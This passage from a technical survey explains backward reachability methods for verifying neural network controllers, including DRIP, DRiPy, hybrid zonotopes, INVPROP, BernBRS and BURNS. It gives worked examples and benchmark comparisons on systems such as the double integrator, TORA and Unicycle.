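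Every set in the sequence is sound. The current outer set contains all the states that lead to the target, so bounds that hold over the set hold for all of those states. Each new set lies inside the previous one, so refinement can't make the approximation worse.

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes, bounded regions with any number of flat sides. Suppose the target contains the states that satisfy Cx ≤ d, where each row of C and d describes one side. A network verifier finds a matrix M and a vector m such that

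Mx + m ≤ Cx' for every x in the current outer set

If x' is in the target, then Cx' ≤ d, so x must satisfy Mx + m ≤ d. The tool adds these inequalities to its description of the outer set. This step requires no linear program, and the sides of the target determine the directions of the new sides.

The hand-solved loop shows how a second pass can help. One side of the target is −x' ≤ 2. Since x' = x − 2y, −x' equals 2y − x. A single lower line y ≥ αx therefore gives (2α − 1)x ≤ −x' ≤ 2. Suppose the verifier sets α = 1 if the region extends at least as far above zero as below it, and α = 0 otherwise. The passes then go as follows:

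| Region | Slope α | New inequality | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | 1 | x ≤ 2 | [−4, 2] |
| [−4, 2] | 0 | x ≥ −2 | [−2, 2] |
| [−2, 2] | 1 | x ≤ 2 | [−2, 2] |

The other side of the target, x' ≤ −1, never removes any states. The first pass removes the states above 2, which changes the relaxation enough for the second pass to remove those below −2. The third pass changes nothing.

Everett and colleagues tested refinement on the same double integrator. With boxes, five rounds helped considerably, but further rounds did nothing. With polytopes, five rounds gave nearly perfect bounds for the first three steps back but left the last two somewhat loose. To tighten those, they bounded the closed loop over the polytope itself instead of over a box around it. Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so they used the weights as the network's input and added a linear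 layer that turns them into states. The complete method reduced the error by a factor of 371 compared with BReach-LP, in about the same time, 0.3 seconds.

DRIP also gave a stronger proof for the robot that can pass on either side of the obstacle. After Everett and colleagues split the target into four cells and refined the bounds 15 times, the one-step outer set lay inside the obstacle. As with the quadrotor, the proof therefore holds for every horizon. It also covers every starting state outside the obstacle in the state space they analysed, whereas the earlier proof covered one initial square for nine steps.

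The amount of computation can rise steeply with more steps. The double integrator has two state variables, so each step starts from a four-sided box, and each round of refinement can add as many sides as the current target has. With a four-sided target and five rounds per step, the polytope can have 24 sides after one step back, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. The number of corners can grow even faster with more state variables. Everett and colleagues note that a tool could enclose each result in a simpler shape, but they didn't need this for the systems they tested, which had only two state variables.

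### DRiPy: refinement for nonlinear plants

DRIP assumes a linear plant. Akinwande and colleagues extended it to nonlinear ones in a method called DRiPy, which also includes disturbances and doesn't need control limits. It starts with the whole operating domain D. For each state variable xᵢ, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest value that satisfies

x' = x + (y + w + e)·δ

with x ∈ D, e ∈ E and x' ∈ X

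Here w is the policy's output at x, which the solver handles with the usual mixed-integer encoding of ReLUs. The vector y stands for the plant dynamics F(x) and can take any value within an enclosure made of flat-sided pieces. The solver then finds the largest value of xᵢ in the same way. These limits define a box, which becomes the new D. DRiPy recomputes the enclosures and the network encoding over this smaller region and solves the problems again.

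The loop stops when

(old volume ÷ new volume) − 1 < threshold

or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Akinwande and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 and a maximum of ten rounds. Stopping early affects only how tight the answer is, because every box along the way is a sound outer approximation.

DRiPy has a concrete and a symbolic version for longer runs. The concrete version repeats the whole procedure with the latest box as the target. The symbolic version for two steps puts both transitions into one problem:

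x'' = x' + (y' + w' + e')·δ and x' = x + (y + w + e)·δ, with x'' ∈ X

Each transition has its own copy of the plant enclosure and the policy, as in the unrolled formula of bounded model checking. A hybrid version runs the concrete calculation first and uses the resulting boxes as the domains for the symbolic one.

### How much refinement helped

Akinwande and colleagues compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, their name for Rober and colleagues' method for nonlinear plants. They went back five symbolic steps on three systems that also appear in the forward benchmarks: the cart on a spring (TORA), the model car (Unicycle) and attitude control. Each system had three policies, with half as many, equally many and twice as many neurons as the competition's controller. The table shows the volume of the outer set, where smaller is better, and the computation time.

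| System and policy | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 0.144 (1.1 s) | 0.167 (1.6 s) | 0.042 (5.2 s) |
| TORA, medium | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| TORA, large | 0.144 (1.4 s) | 0.166 (2.5 s) | 0.042 (6.7 s) |
| Unicycle, small | 1,840 (5,501 s) | 151 (61 s) | 40 (1,898 s) |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
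| Unicycle, large | 1,820 (4,740 s) | 151 (101 s) | 42 (1,611 s) |
| Attitude, small | 373,000 (1,872 s) | 25,700 (78 s) | 125 (1,166 s) |
| Attitude, medium | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |
| Attitude, large | 373,000 (2,257 s) | 25,700 (146 s) | 125 (627 s) |

On TORA, HyBReach-MILP was the fastest. It also gave smaller sets than DRiPy without refinement, because it represents the nonlinear terms more precisely. With refinement, DRiPy took a few more seconds and gave the smaller sets. On the other two systems, DRiPy was faster and gave smaller sets with or without refinement. The medium Unicycle policy took much less time than the other two Unicycle policies because the refinement loop needed fewer rounds.

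The time limit explains part of the difference. Each solver call could run for at most 900 seconds, and HyBReach-MILP often reached that limit on the harder systems. When a call ran out of time, the researchers used the best bound the solver had proved, which is sound but may be loose. HyBReach-MILP also used a coarser model of the attitude plant because it timed out with the finer one. The results compare the methods only within these limits, so they don't show how tight HyBReach-MILP's sets would be with unlimited time.

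The attitude operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's outer set fills 63 per cent of it, so it rules out only about a third of the domain. DRiPy's set fills 4 per cent without refinement and 0.02 per cent with it. Even the refined set has about 290,000 times the volume of the unsafe set, or roughly eight times the width in each of the six variables. Some of that growth may be real rather than approximation error, since a policy that draws states together gives a small target many predecessors.

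The listed Unicycle settings are inconsistent. The operating domain allows speeds up to 1, but the initial speeds are between 1.5 and 1.51. A backward set confined to that domain can't overlap the initial set under any policy, so the lack of overlap would not prove avoidance. One of the two ranges may be a misprint. The comparison of volumes doesn't depend on the initial set.

### A gap that refinement cannot find

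The hand-solved loop shows a limit of refinement. DRiPy would start with the domain [−4, 4] and look for the smallest and largest states that lead to [−2, −1]. With an exact encoding of the ReLU, these are −2 and 2, so the outer set is [−2, 2]. A second round over [−2, 2] finds the same bounds, and refinement stops.

The interval [−2, 2] includes the gap between the two true pieces, [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. The initial set lies in that gap, so the check is inconclusive. A tighter relaxation wouldn't help because [−2, 2] is already the smallest interval that contains both pieces. DRIP's polytopes wouldn't help either, since a polytope in one dimension is an interval.

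Splitting the target does not help here, because every target state has one predecessor on each side of zero. The state −1.2, for example, has the predecessors −1.2 and 1.2. However small the target pieces are, the interval enclosing each piece's predecessors still contains the gap.

Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. The states that lead to the target are then [−2, −1] on the left half and [1, 2] on the right half, and neither piece touches the initial set. But the tool has to keep the two pieces separate when it takes another step back. Rober and colleagues' algorithms enclose all the cells for a target piece in one box before they continue, and that box would be [−2, 2] again.

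Forward search had no such difficulty with this loop, since a single interval with linear bounds was enough to prove the first step safe.

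## Exact and refined preimages of neural policies

The backprojection set of the hand-solved loop has two pieces, [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. Boxes and polytopes are convex, meaning they contain the line segment between any two of their points, so any single box or polytope that contains both pieces also contains the gap between them.

Convexity also limits inner approximations. If [−2, −1] were a goal, a convex inner set could contain at most one of the two pieces, so it would leave out at least half the states that reach the goal. To avoid these problems, a verifier can describe the true set exactly or cover it with many convex pieces. Engineers can also replace the network with one that is easier to analyse.

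### Zonotopes with switches

A zonotope consists of a centre plus a few vectors, or generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The interval [1, 2], for example, is the set of values 1.5 + 0.5ξ with ξ between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has generators whose multipliers can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that all the multipliers must satisfy. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, use sets of the form

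Z = { Gξ + Hβ + c : every ξᵢ ∈ [−1, 1], every βⱼ ∈ {−1, 1}, Pξ + Qβ = r }

The columns of G and H are the generators, c is the centre, and P, Q and r define the equations. Fixing every βⱼ leaves a convex polytope, so a hybrid zonotope with n binary variables is a union of up to 2ⁿ convex polytopes.

One binary variable is enough for the hand-solved loop. The expression 1.5β + 0.5ξ ranges over exactly [−2, −1] when β = −1 and exactly [1, 2] when β = 1.

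### The graph of a policy

The graph of a function is the set of all its input-output pairs. For a ReLU over [−4, 4], the graph consists of two line segments, from (−4, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (4, 4). With the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the points on it are

x = 2ξ₁ + 2ξ₂ − 2β

y = 2ξ₂ − β + 1

If β = 1, the equations force ξ₂ to be zero. Then y = 0, and x = 2ξ₁ − 2 runs from −4 to 0. If β = −1, they force ξ₁ to be zero, and x and y both equal 2ξ₂ + 2, which runs from 0 to 4. The equations need four more continuous variables for this, which don't appear in x or y.

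Hybrid zonotopes are closed under linear maps and intersections, so the same construction works for a whole network, one layer at a time. It gives the exact set of pairs (x, u(x)) for all x in a chosen state region. Each neuron adds one binary variable, six continuous variables and five equations. In an earlier construction by two of the same researchers, the size of the description grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

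Control limits fit into the same description because two extra ReLUs can clip a number exactly. If the limits are a and b, the clipped version of v is

a + ReLU(b − a − ReLU(b − v))

### One step back without inverting anything

Suppose the plant is linear, x' = Ax + Bv, and the target X is a hybrid zonotope. A state x is in the backprojection set if the policy's graph contains a pair (x, v) for which Ax + Bv is in X. To compute this set, the verifier combines the variables and equations of the graph with those of the target, adds equations that set Ax + Bv equal to a point in the target, and keeps only the x part of each pair. The matrices of the new set follow in closed form, so this step needs no optimisation. It also needs no inverse, because the graph represents inputs and outputs in the same way.

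In the hand-solved loop, the next state is x − 2y = 2ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ − 2, and the points of the target are −1.5 + 0.5τ with τ between −1 and 1. The extra equation is

2ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ − 2 = −1.5 + 0.5τ

For β = 1, the left side equals x, so x lies in [−2, −1]. For β = −1, it equals −x, so x lies in [1, 2]. These two intervals are the true pieces of the preimage. To go back another step, the verifier uses the result as the new target. It never has to enclose the pieces in a box, so the set still excludes the gap between them.

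### An exact test and its cost

The safety test adds equations that make x equal to a point of the initial set. A mixed-integer solver then finds the solution that minimizes the largest |ξᵢ|. If this minimum is greater than 1, the backprojection set and the initial set don't overlap. A system that starts outside the unsafe set avoids it for T steps if and only if it passes this test for every number of steps from 1 to T, so an overlap is a real failure of the modelled system.

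The "if and only if" holds only when the state region over which the verifier built the graph is large enough that no run leaves it and returns. The backward sets contain only runs that stay in this region, so the test would miss a run that left and returned.

For a network with N neurons, the description of the set t steps back has t·N binary variables, plus any from the target and the state region. The description grows only linearly with the horizon, but each binary variable doubles the number of combinations the solver may have to consider. The unrolled formula of bounded model checking involves the same either-or choices, but engineers can reuse the backward sets for other initial sets.

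Far fewer combinations may be possible in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a 12-neuron network that imitated a damped pendulum with no controller. The five-step set had 60 binary variables, which allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, but only 31 satisfied the equations, so the set was a union of 31 polytopes.

Computing the pendulum's exact sets for 1 to 50 steps took 0.9 seconds with hybrid zonotopes and 70 seconds with reachable polyhedral marching, an earlier exact method that works through activation patterns. The times are not fully comparable, because assembling a hybrid zonotope's matrices doesn't determine which combinations are possible. A solver has to do that work later, when it checks a property of the set.

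The test with an actual policy used the double integrator. The policy had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and two more ReLUs clipped its output to [−1, 1], so the five-step set has 85 binary variables. Computing all five sets took 0.007 seconds, and checking them took 0.56 seconds and proved the system safe. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, run with their default settings, both returned boxes that led to false alarms. Exact sets can therefore decide a case that outer boxes leave open, but a test with 15 neurons is little evidence of how the solver would perform with hundreds.

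If the solver is too slow, the verifier can let each β take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the test into a linear program. But then 1.5β + 0.5ξ covers the whole interval [−2, 2], and the gap disappears again.

### Nonlinear plants

Hybrid zonotopes have flat sides, so they can't represent a curved set exactly. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu therefore enclose a nonlinear plant in a hybrid zonotope and compute outer sets. They cover the curve of each nonlinear term with a chain of polygons, and a chain with N breakpoints adds N − 1 binary variables.

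One kind of enclosure has the same error margin everywhere. Another, from a method called OVERT, has a margin that varies with the distance from the breakpoints. The OVERT enclosure gave tighter backward sets but needs more continuous variables and equations to describe. A refinement step then recomputes the enclosure over the ranges that the latest backward sets occupy, much as DRIP recomputes its bounds on the closed loop.

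The test system was a Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables and a cubic term:

x₁' = x₁ + 0.3x₂

x₂' = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3v

The policy again had hidden layers of 10 and 5 ReLUs, and Zhang and colleagues computed backward sets for up to eight steps. For the five-step set, one round of refinement removed most of the excess, and further rounds made no difference. They also analysed a policy with smooth tanh activations, which need their own enclosure. A leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero instead of being flat there, can still be described exactly because its graph consists of straight lines.

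### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy's control input depends on its memory as well as the current state. Zhang and Xu (2026) handle this in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* by computing the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is a starting state with an empty memory and xₜ is the state reached from it at step t. Restricting xₜ to a target gives the backward set, and restricting x₁ to an initial set gives the forward set.

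The method also lets the user limit the number of binary variables. It ranks unstable neurons by the area of their relaxation triangle, which is −l·u/2 for an input range from l to u. A neuron whose input lies between −1 and 3 scores 1.5, while one whose input lies between −0.1 and 3 scores 0.15. The highest-scoring neurons get an exact description with a binary variable, and the others get the triangle relaxation. The resulting sets are sound for any limit, never grow as the limit is raised, and become exact once it covers every unstable neuron.

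Zhang and Xu's example has two carts with springs and dampers, described by four state variables. A recurrent network with 4 units models the carts, and another with 8 units is the policy. Nine neurons were unstable by step 5, so nine binary variables gave exact forward sets. Limiting the number of binary variables to two gave larger sets. Zhang and Xu also computed the initial states that lead to a small unsafe region at step 5, and used them to construct the unsafe runs. These results are exact only for the network that models the carts, which may differ from the real plant.

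They generally prefer the forward direction for proving safety. A forward calculation needs the graph only over the initial set, whereas a backward calculation usually needs it over the whole state domain. More neurons can be unstable over the larger region, and each requires a binary variable or a relaxation.

### Letting the target tighten the bounds

Linear bounds avoid binary variables, but a backward search may have to start with loose bounds over the whole operating domain. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, by Kotha, Brix and colleagues, presents INVPROP, a method that tightens these bounds by using the requirement that the network's output land in the target.

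Let f be the closed loop over one step, and suppose the target contains the outputs that satisfy Hf(x) + d ≤ 0. To find one flat side of an outer set, we choose a direction c and look for the smallest value of c·x among the inputs that lead to the target. INVPROP replaces the target constraint with a penalty:

minimum over x in D of c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d), with γ ≥ 0

The multipliers in γ, called dual variables, set the weight of the penalty. For any input that leads to the target, Hf(x) + d is zero or negative, so the second term can't increase the total. The minimum is therefore never higher than the true answer, so every choice of γ gives a sound bound. Since f is now part of the quantity to minimise, ordinary bound propagation can handle it.

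The hand-solved loop shows the effect. We want an upper limit on the states in [−4, 4] that lead to [−2, −1]. One side of the target is f(x) ≥ −2, which is the same as −f(x) − 2 ≤ 0. With c = −1 and γ = 1, the quantity to minimise is

−x + (2y − x − 2) = 2y − 2x − 2

Because y ≥ x, this is at least −2, so the bound is −x ≥ −2, or x ≤ 2. With γ = 0, the target has no influence and the same calculation gives only x ≤ 4. For the lower limit, c = 1 and γ = 1 give 2y − 2, which is at least −2 because y ≥ 0, so x ≥ −2.

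INVPROP searches for good values of γ and good slopes for the ReLU bounds by gradient ascent, which runs on graphics processors and doesn't need a linear-programming solver. It tightens the ranges of neurons inside the network in the same way. Each of these ranges depends on later layers as well as earlier ones, so INVPROP sweeps through the layers repeatedly until the bounds stop improving.

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on the double integrator, going back ten steps and using 40 flat sides for each set. The table gives the volume of the outer set divided by the volume of the true set, which they estimated from a million samples.

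| Method | Volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| INVPROP | 1.46 | 17.9 s |

At ten steps back, repeated sweeps reduced the volume of the outer set by four orders of magnitude. Some of INVPROP's advantage must also come from the shape of its sets, since ReBReach-LP returns boxes. On a quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP's sets were 257 times tighter than those of earlier work, and it ran about 3.3 times as fast.

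INVPROP achieved the ratio of 1.46 with a single convex set per step, so the double integrator's true sets must be fairly close to convex. The true set for the hand-solved loop is not convex, and INVPROP's best single set for it is [−2, 2]. For such cases, Kotha and colleagues split the input domain, bound each part separately and take the union. Splitting at 0 makes the bounds exact and gives [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2].

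### Covering the set from inside and outside

INVPROP computes only outer sets. PREMAP, which Xiyue Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, can compute inner or outer sets in separate runs. It approximates the preimage with a union of polytopes and, according to Albool and Shoukry, can split on ReLU neurons as well as on inputs.

Linear bounds can produce both kinds of polytope. Suppose the target is Hy ≤ h and a verifier has found linear functions L and U with

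L(x) ≤ Hf(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in a region

Every input in the region with U(x) ≤ h reaches the target, so these inputs form an inner polytope. Every input that reaches the target satisfies L(x) ≤ h, so the inputs satisfying this condition form an outer polytope. Splitting the region brings L and U closer together, which also brings the two polytopes closer.

In the hand-solved loop, the triangle relaxation over [−4, 4] allows next states as low as −4 from every starting state, so no state is certain to land in [−2, −1] and the inner polytope is empty. Once the verifier fixes the neuron as on or off, the upper and lower bounds coincide, and the inner and outer polytopes both equal the part of the true preimage on that side.

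With one neuron and one state variable, splitting the neuron is the same as splitting the input at zero. The choice matters in larger problems because, when a network has many inputs, each input usually accounts for only a small part of a neuron's range. Halving one input's interval therefore hardly changes the bounds, while splitting a neuron directly tightens that neuron's range.

### Networks built from Bernstein polynomials

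Albool and Shoukry analyse networks whose activation functions are easier to bound. Each activation is a polynomial over a stated range [l, u], written as

σ(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + cₙBₙ(z)

where Bᵢ(z) = (n choose i)·(z − l)ⁱ·(u − z)ⁿ⁻ⁱ / (u − l)ⁿ. The functions Bᵢ, called Bernstein polynomials, are never negative on this range and always add up to 1. The value of σ is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients, and it has to lie between the smallest and the largest of them.

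For example, the coefficients 0, 1 and 0 on [0, 1] give σ(z) = 2z(1 − z). These coefficients bound σ between 0 and 1, although its true maximum is 0.5. If we split the interval at z = 0.5, averaging gives coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the left half and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the right half. The upper bound is now 0.5, which is exact.

BernBRS uses these coefficients to enclose each activation between two parallel lines, and passes the lines through the network to get L and U. It then works backward from the target to narrow the range of each neuron. If an activation only rises or only falls over its range, BernBRS can invert it numerically, rounding outward so that no valid input is lost. BernBRS discards regions that can't reach the target, adds regions that must reach it to the inner set, and splits the rest.

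The parallel lines also help BernBRS choose where to split, because they make the gap between L and U exactly the sum of one contribution from each neuron. Halving a neuron's range reduces its contribution by about three quarters, so BernBRS can estimate the benefit of each split in advance. It can also restrict several neurons in one step. Dividing the ranges of p neurons into three parts each would normally create 3ᵖ regions, but BernBRS nests the restrictions and creates at most 2p + 1.

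### What BernBRS achieved

Albool and Shoukry first ran 859 trials on small random networks with two inputs. They found no point in an inner set that the network mapped outside the target, and no point outside an outer set that it mapped into the target. They then tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, using small boxes around test images. They chose each target so that its preimage filled about half of the box, so using the whole box as the outer set would score about 0.5, where 1 is exact.

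On the smallest classifier of handwritten digits, the inner set contained 85 per cent of the true set, but results were weaker for larger networks. For two classifiers of everyday objects, each with four layers of 500 neurons, the inner sets contained 48 and 2 per cent of the true sets. For the second, the outer set scored 0.508, hardly better than the whole box. Albool and Shoukry also adapted Rober and colleagues' box method to these networks and gave it about the same computation time. The adapted method produced an empty inner set in all 108 runs and returned the whole box as the outer set in 105.

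The control task was HalfCheetah, a simulated legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 actuators. Its policy had one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons. The robot fell in 8 of 50 simulated runs, and Albool and Shoukry analysed five of the falls. They replaced the simulator with linear approximations along each recorded run and merged these with the policy into one 40-layer network covering 20 steps of the control loop.

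For each of the five falls, BernBRS searched for states up to 20 steps (one second) earlier from which the robot would pitch by at least 1 radian at a chosen moment. Using 20 horizons and two sizes of starting box for each fall took 200 computations in total. The resulting certificates apply to the linearised model, not the simulator, where a foot touching the ground at a different moment can change the dynamics.

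### The price of a special architecture

BernBRS can't analyse an existing ReLU policy directly. Engineers would have to train a new policy with Bernstein activations, either from scratch or to imitate the old one, and the proof would apply only to the new network.

Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last block of TinyBERT, a text classifier. The copy gave the same answer as TinyBERT on 99.2 per cent of test sentences. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of 6,321 ways to replace one word in a sentence leave the copy's answer unchanged. TinyBERT's own answer stayed the same in all 6,321 cases, but this is a test of those particular words and not a proof about TinyBERT.

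The same level of agreement would be less reassuring for a controller. A disagreement rate of 0.8 per cent is one decision in 125, and a single different command can send the system along a path that the proof doesn't cover. The safest course would be to deploy the Bernstein network itself, if it controls the machine well enough.

### Comparing the representations

The table compares what each method accepts, what it guarantees and the largest control example in the work described here.

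| Method | Policy | Plant | Target | Guarantee | Largest control example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes, linear plant | ReLU | Linear | Union of polytopes | Exact | Double integrator: 2 state variables, 15 neurons, 5 steps |
| Hybrid zonotopes, nonlinear plant | ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh or sigmoid | Nonlinear | Union of polytopes | Outer set | Duffing oscillator: 2 state variables, 15 neurons, 8 steps |
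| Hybrid zonotopes, recurrent | Recurrent ReLU | Recurrent network | Union of polytopes | Exact, or outer with fewer binary variables | Two carts: 4 state variables, 8 policy units, up to step 5 |
| INVPROP | ReLU | Linear in these tests | Polytope | Outer set | Quadrotor: 6 state variables |
| BernBRS | Bernstein polynomials | Linearised | Polyhedron | Inner and outer sets | HalfCheetah: 17 state variables, 128 neurons, 20 steps |

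PREMAP also requires ReLU networks, but unlike INVPROP it can provide inner sets. An exact set can serve as an inner or outer set.

The example with the most state variables has the narrowest guarantee, which holds only for a special network and a plant that is linear along one recorded run. The exact results for an unmodified policy and a linear plant come from a system with two state variables. No benchmark covers all five rows, so the table can't show which method would scale best.

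None of these examples includes a disturbance, so each method computes or approximates a plain backprojection set. For a linear plant, hybrid zonotopes could describe the may-set with a few extra continuous variables for the disturbance. The must-set is harder to describe because the condition must hold for every disturbance, not just one that the solver can choose.

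## Proving that a goal set will be reached

To prove that every start reaches a goal set, a verifier needs an inner approximation of the goal's must-set. Errors can shrink this approximation until it is empty. In a search for an unsafe set, errors instead enlarge an outer approximation, which can grow until it covers most of the domain.

Some of the shrinkage occurs even when the sets are computed exactly. In the disturbed hand-solved loop, x' = −|x| + e with |e| ≤ 0.2, the must-set of [−2, −1] has two pieces, each 0.6 wide for one step and 0.2 wide for two. The three-step set is empty. Approximation error shrinks the sets further. Suppose a tool returns 1.25 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.75 for one step, which leaves out only 0.05 at each edge. Using that set as the target for the next step back gives 1.45 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.55, whose pieces are half as wide as those of the true two-step set.

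Must-sets can also grow. In the loop x' = x/2 + e with the same disturbance, every state in [−1.6, 1.6] is certain to reach the goal [−1, 1] in one step, and every state in [−2.8, 2.8] in two steps. A tool with large errors can return an empty inner set even when the true must-set is growing, so an empty inner set doesn't disprove the reach property.

### BURNS and the nearest miss

The algorithm in *BURNS* builds an inner set from simulated successes. For a goal G that lies t steps ahead, it works as follows:

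1. It samples states until it finds a state c whose simulated run is in G after t steps.
2. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest distance ε from c to a state that can miss G.
3. All states within ε of c form a ball, which joins the inner set.
4. The algorithm repeats this for other samples and takes the union of the balls.

The optimisation in step 2 is

minimise ε subject to ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε and xₜ outside the interior of G

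where xₜ is the state that the loop reaches from x after t steps. The tests measured distance by the largest difference in any one state variable, so each "ball" was a box with equal sides.

The solver works with a relaxed plant, in which each state has several possible outcomes, including the real one. Every real miss is also a miss in the relaxed loop, so the nearest relaxed miss is at least as close to c as the nearest real one. The relaxation can therefore shrink the ball around c but never enlarge it. If the solver runs out of time, the tool has to use the lower bound on ε that the solver has proved, because the best solution found so far may overstate the distance to the nearest miss, and a ball of that size could contain states that miss the goal.

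*BURNS* considers systems without disturbances, but the optimisation can include e as another free variable. In the hand-solved loop, the nearest possible miss to the sample 1.4 is at 1.2, which gives the ball [1.2, 1.6]. The sample 1.7 gives [1.6, 1.8], and −1.5 gives [−1.8, −1.2]. These three balls cover the one-step must-set. The gap between the set's two pieces causes no difficulty because the tool never has to enclose both in one shape.

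A final optimisation searches the initial set for a state that lies outside every ball from every step. If there is none, the inner sets together contain all the initial states, and the reach property holds. Different initial states may reach the goal set at different times. With two state variables, seven steps and 25 balls per step, this check has 700 binary variables.

*BURNS* reports a test on a robot moving in a plane, controlled by a policy with three layers of ten neurons each. The table shows how much of the true backward set the balls covered, estimated from 10,000 random samples per step.

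| Balls per step | One step back | Seven steps back | All steps together | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

The tool proved that every start in one small square reaches the goal when it used 15 or 25 balls per step. Five balls per step left part of that square uncovered. For a second square, the check failed at every setting, which is inconclusive by itself. The seventh step took more than half of the solving time because its optimisation contains seven copies of the plant and the policy.

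### Proposing a box and checking it

Akinwande and colleagues start instead from an outer box that contains every state that could reach the goal. Inside it they look for a smaller box B from which a forward analysis can prove success:

maximise the volume of B, subject to REACH(B) ⊆ G

REACH(B) is an outer approximation of the states that the system can reach from B, so if REACH(B) fits inside G, B is part of the must-set. The three methods differ in how they choose B.

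SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and pulls in its sides. If the outer box has centre c and half-widths r, SHARP considers the boxes

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ρᵢ·rᵢ for every state variable i, with each ρᵢ between 0 and 1

SHARP adjusts the factors ρᵢ with a line search based on golden-section search, which narrows a range by a fixed ratio and usually needs fewer tests than halving it. Each test is a forward analysis, so the search can still take a long time. The final box needs no further check because it has already passed the test.

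CRISP and CLEAN use sampling to reduce the number of forward analyses. They spread sample states evenly through the outer box and label a sample a success if all its possible successors are in the goal. CRISP takes the convex hull of the successes, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, and fits the largest box it can inside the hull. CLEAN finds the largest box that lies inside the outer box and contains no failed sample. The solver needs binary variables to choose, for each failed sample, at least one state variable along which the box excludes it.

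Sampling leaves the states between the samples untested, so a sound forward analysis must certify the candidate box. If the analysis fails, that box becomes the new outer box, and sampling starts again inside it. After a set number of failed analyses, ten in the published tests, the method returns the empty set. A tool can avoid some failed analyses by first drawing extra samples from the candidate box and trimming it until it contains no failing samples.

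Akinwande and colleagues find the "largest" box by maximising the sum of its half-widths instead of its volume, which keeps the optimisation simple. This can favour long, thin boxes. For example, a box with half-widths of 3 and 0.1 has a larger sum than one with half-widths of 1.5 and 1.5, although the second box has 7.5 times the area.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) had outlined the same three methods in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, calling them Golden Section Search, Iterative Convex Hull and Largest Empty Box. SHARP's predecessor in that paper scaled every side by the same factor.

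### Two pieces and one box

The hand-solved loop is a hard case for all three methods. The smallest box around its one-step may-set is [−2.2, 2.2], which is centred on zero. Every box that SHARP can form is [−2.2ρ, 2.2ρ] for some ρ, so it contains zero. From zero, the next state is between −0.2 and 0.2, which is outside the goal. SHARP therefore finds no valid box, although the must-set makes up more than a quarter of the outer box.

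CRISP finds successful samples on both sides of zero. Their hull is close to [−1.8, 1.8] and includes the gap between the pieces, so the forward analysis rejects it. The next round samples from [−1.8, 1.8], finds the same two groups and proposes nearly the same box. Trimming would help only if it happened to remove one whole side.

Suppose CLEAN's samples are 0.1 apart. The samples at 1.1 and 1.9 fail and all those between succeed, so CLEAN can propose a box from just above 1.1 to just below 1.9. The forward analysis rejects this box too. From 1.15, for example, a disturbance of +0.2 leads to −0.95, outside the goal. Denser sampling brings the proposed box closer to [1.2, 1.8], but the box always extends to the nearest failed samples, which lie beyond the true edges, so it must be trimmed slightly at both ends to pass. If trimming reduces it to [1.25, 1.75], the next states range from −1.95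 to −1.05, all in the goal.

The forward analysis must also be tight enough to verify a valid box. The neuron is on throughout [1.25, 1.75], so linear bounds are exact there. Plain interval arithmetic gives next states from −2.45 to −0.55, a range too wide to verify the same box.

CLEAN could equally well propose a box near [−1.8, −1.2], which is much more useful for a longer run. After any step the state is at most 0.2, so no state leads to [1.2, 1.8], and a tool that used that piece as its next target would immediately get an empty set. Using [−1.8, −1.2] instead gives the full two-step must-set, 1.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.6. The two boxes have the same size, so their volume doesn't show which is more useful. *BURNS* avoids this choice by keeping both pieces.

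### How the methods compared

Akinwande and colleagues compared the three methods with BURNS on the cart, car and attitude systems from their outer-set tests, going back five steps from each goal. The table gives the inner set's volume (larger is better), in units of 0.0001, and the computation time. "3 × 50" means three hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

| System and policy | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
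|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 3 × 50 | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.185 (6.6 s) | 3.82 (8.5 s) | 0.024 (6.8 s) |
| TORA, 3 × 100 | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.185 (6.7 s) | 3.82 (8.8 s) | 0.024 (6.8 s) |
| TORA, 3 × 200 | 4.70 (66 s) | 0.766 (10.8 s) | 3.84 (14.2 s) | 0.024 (10.3 s) |
| Unicycle, 1 × 250 | Zero volume (606 s) | 58.8 (158 s) | 194 (137 s) | 167 (50 s) |
| Unicycle, 1 × 500 | Zero volume (1,524 s) | 58.9 (126 s) | 343 (117 s) | 147 (36 s) |
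| Unicycle, 1 × 1,000 | Zero volume (1,001 s) | 58.5 (219 s) | 85.9 (191 s) | 161 (73 s) |
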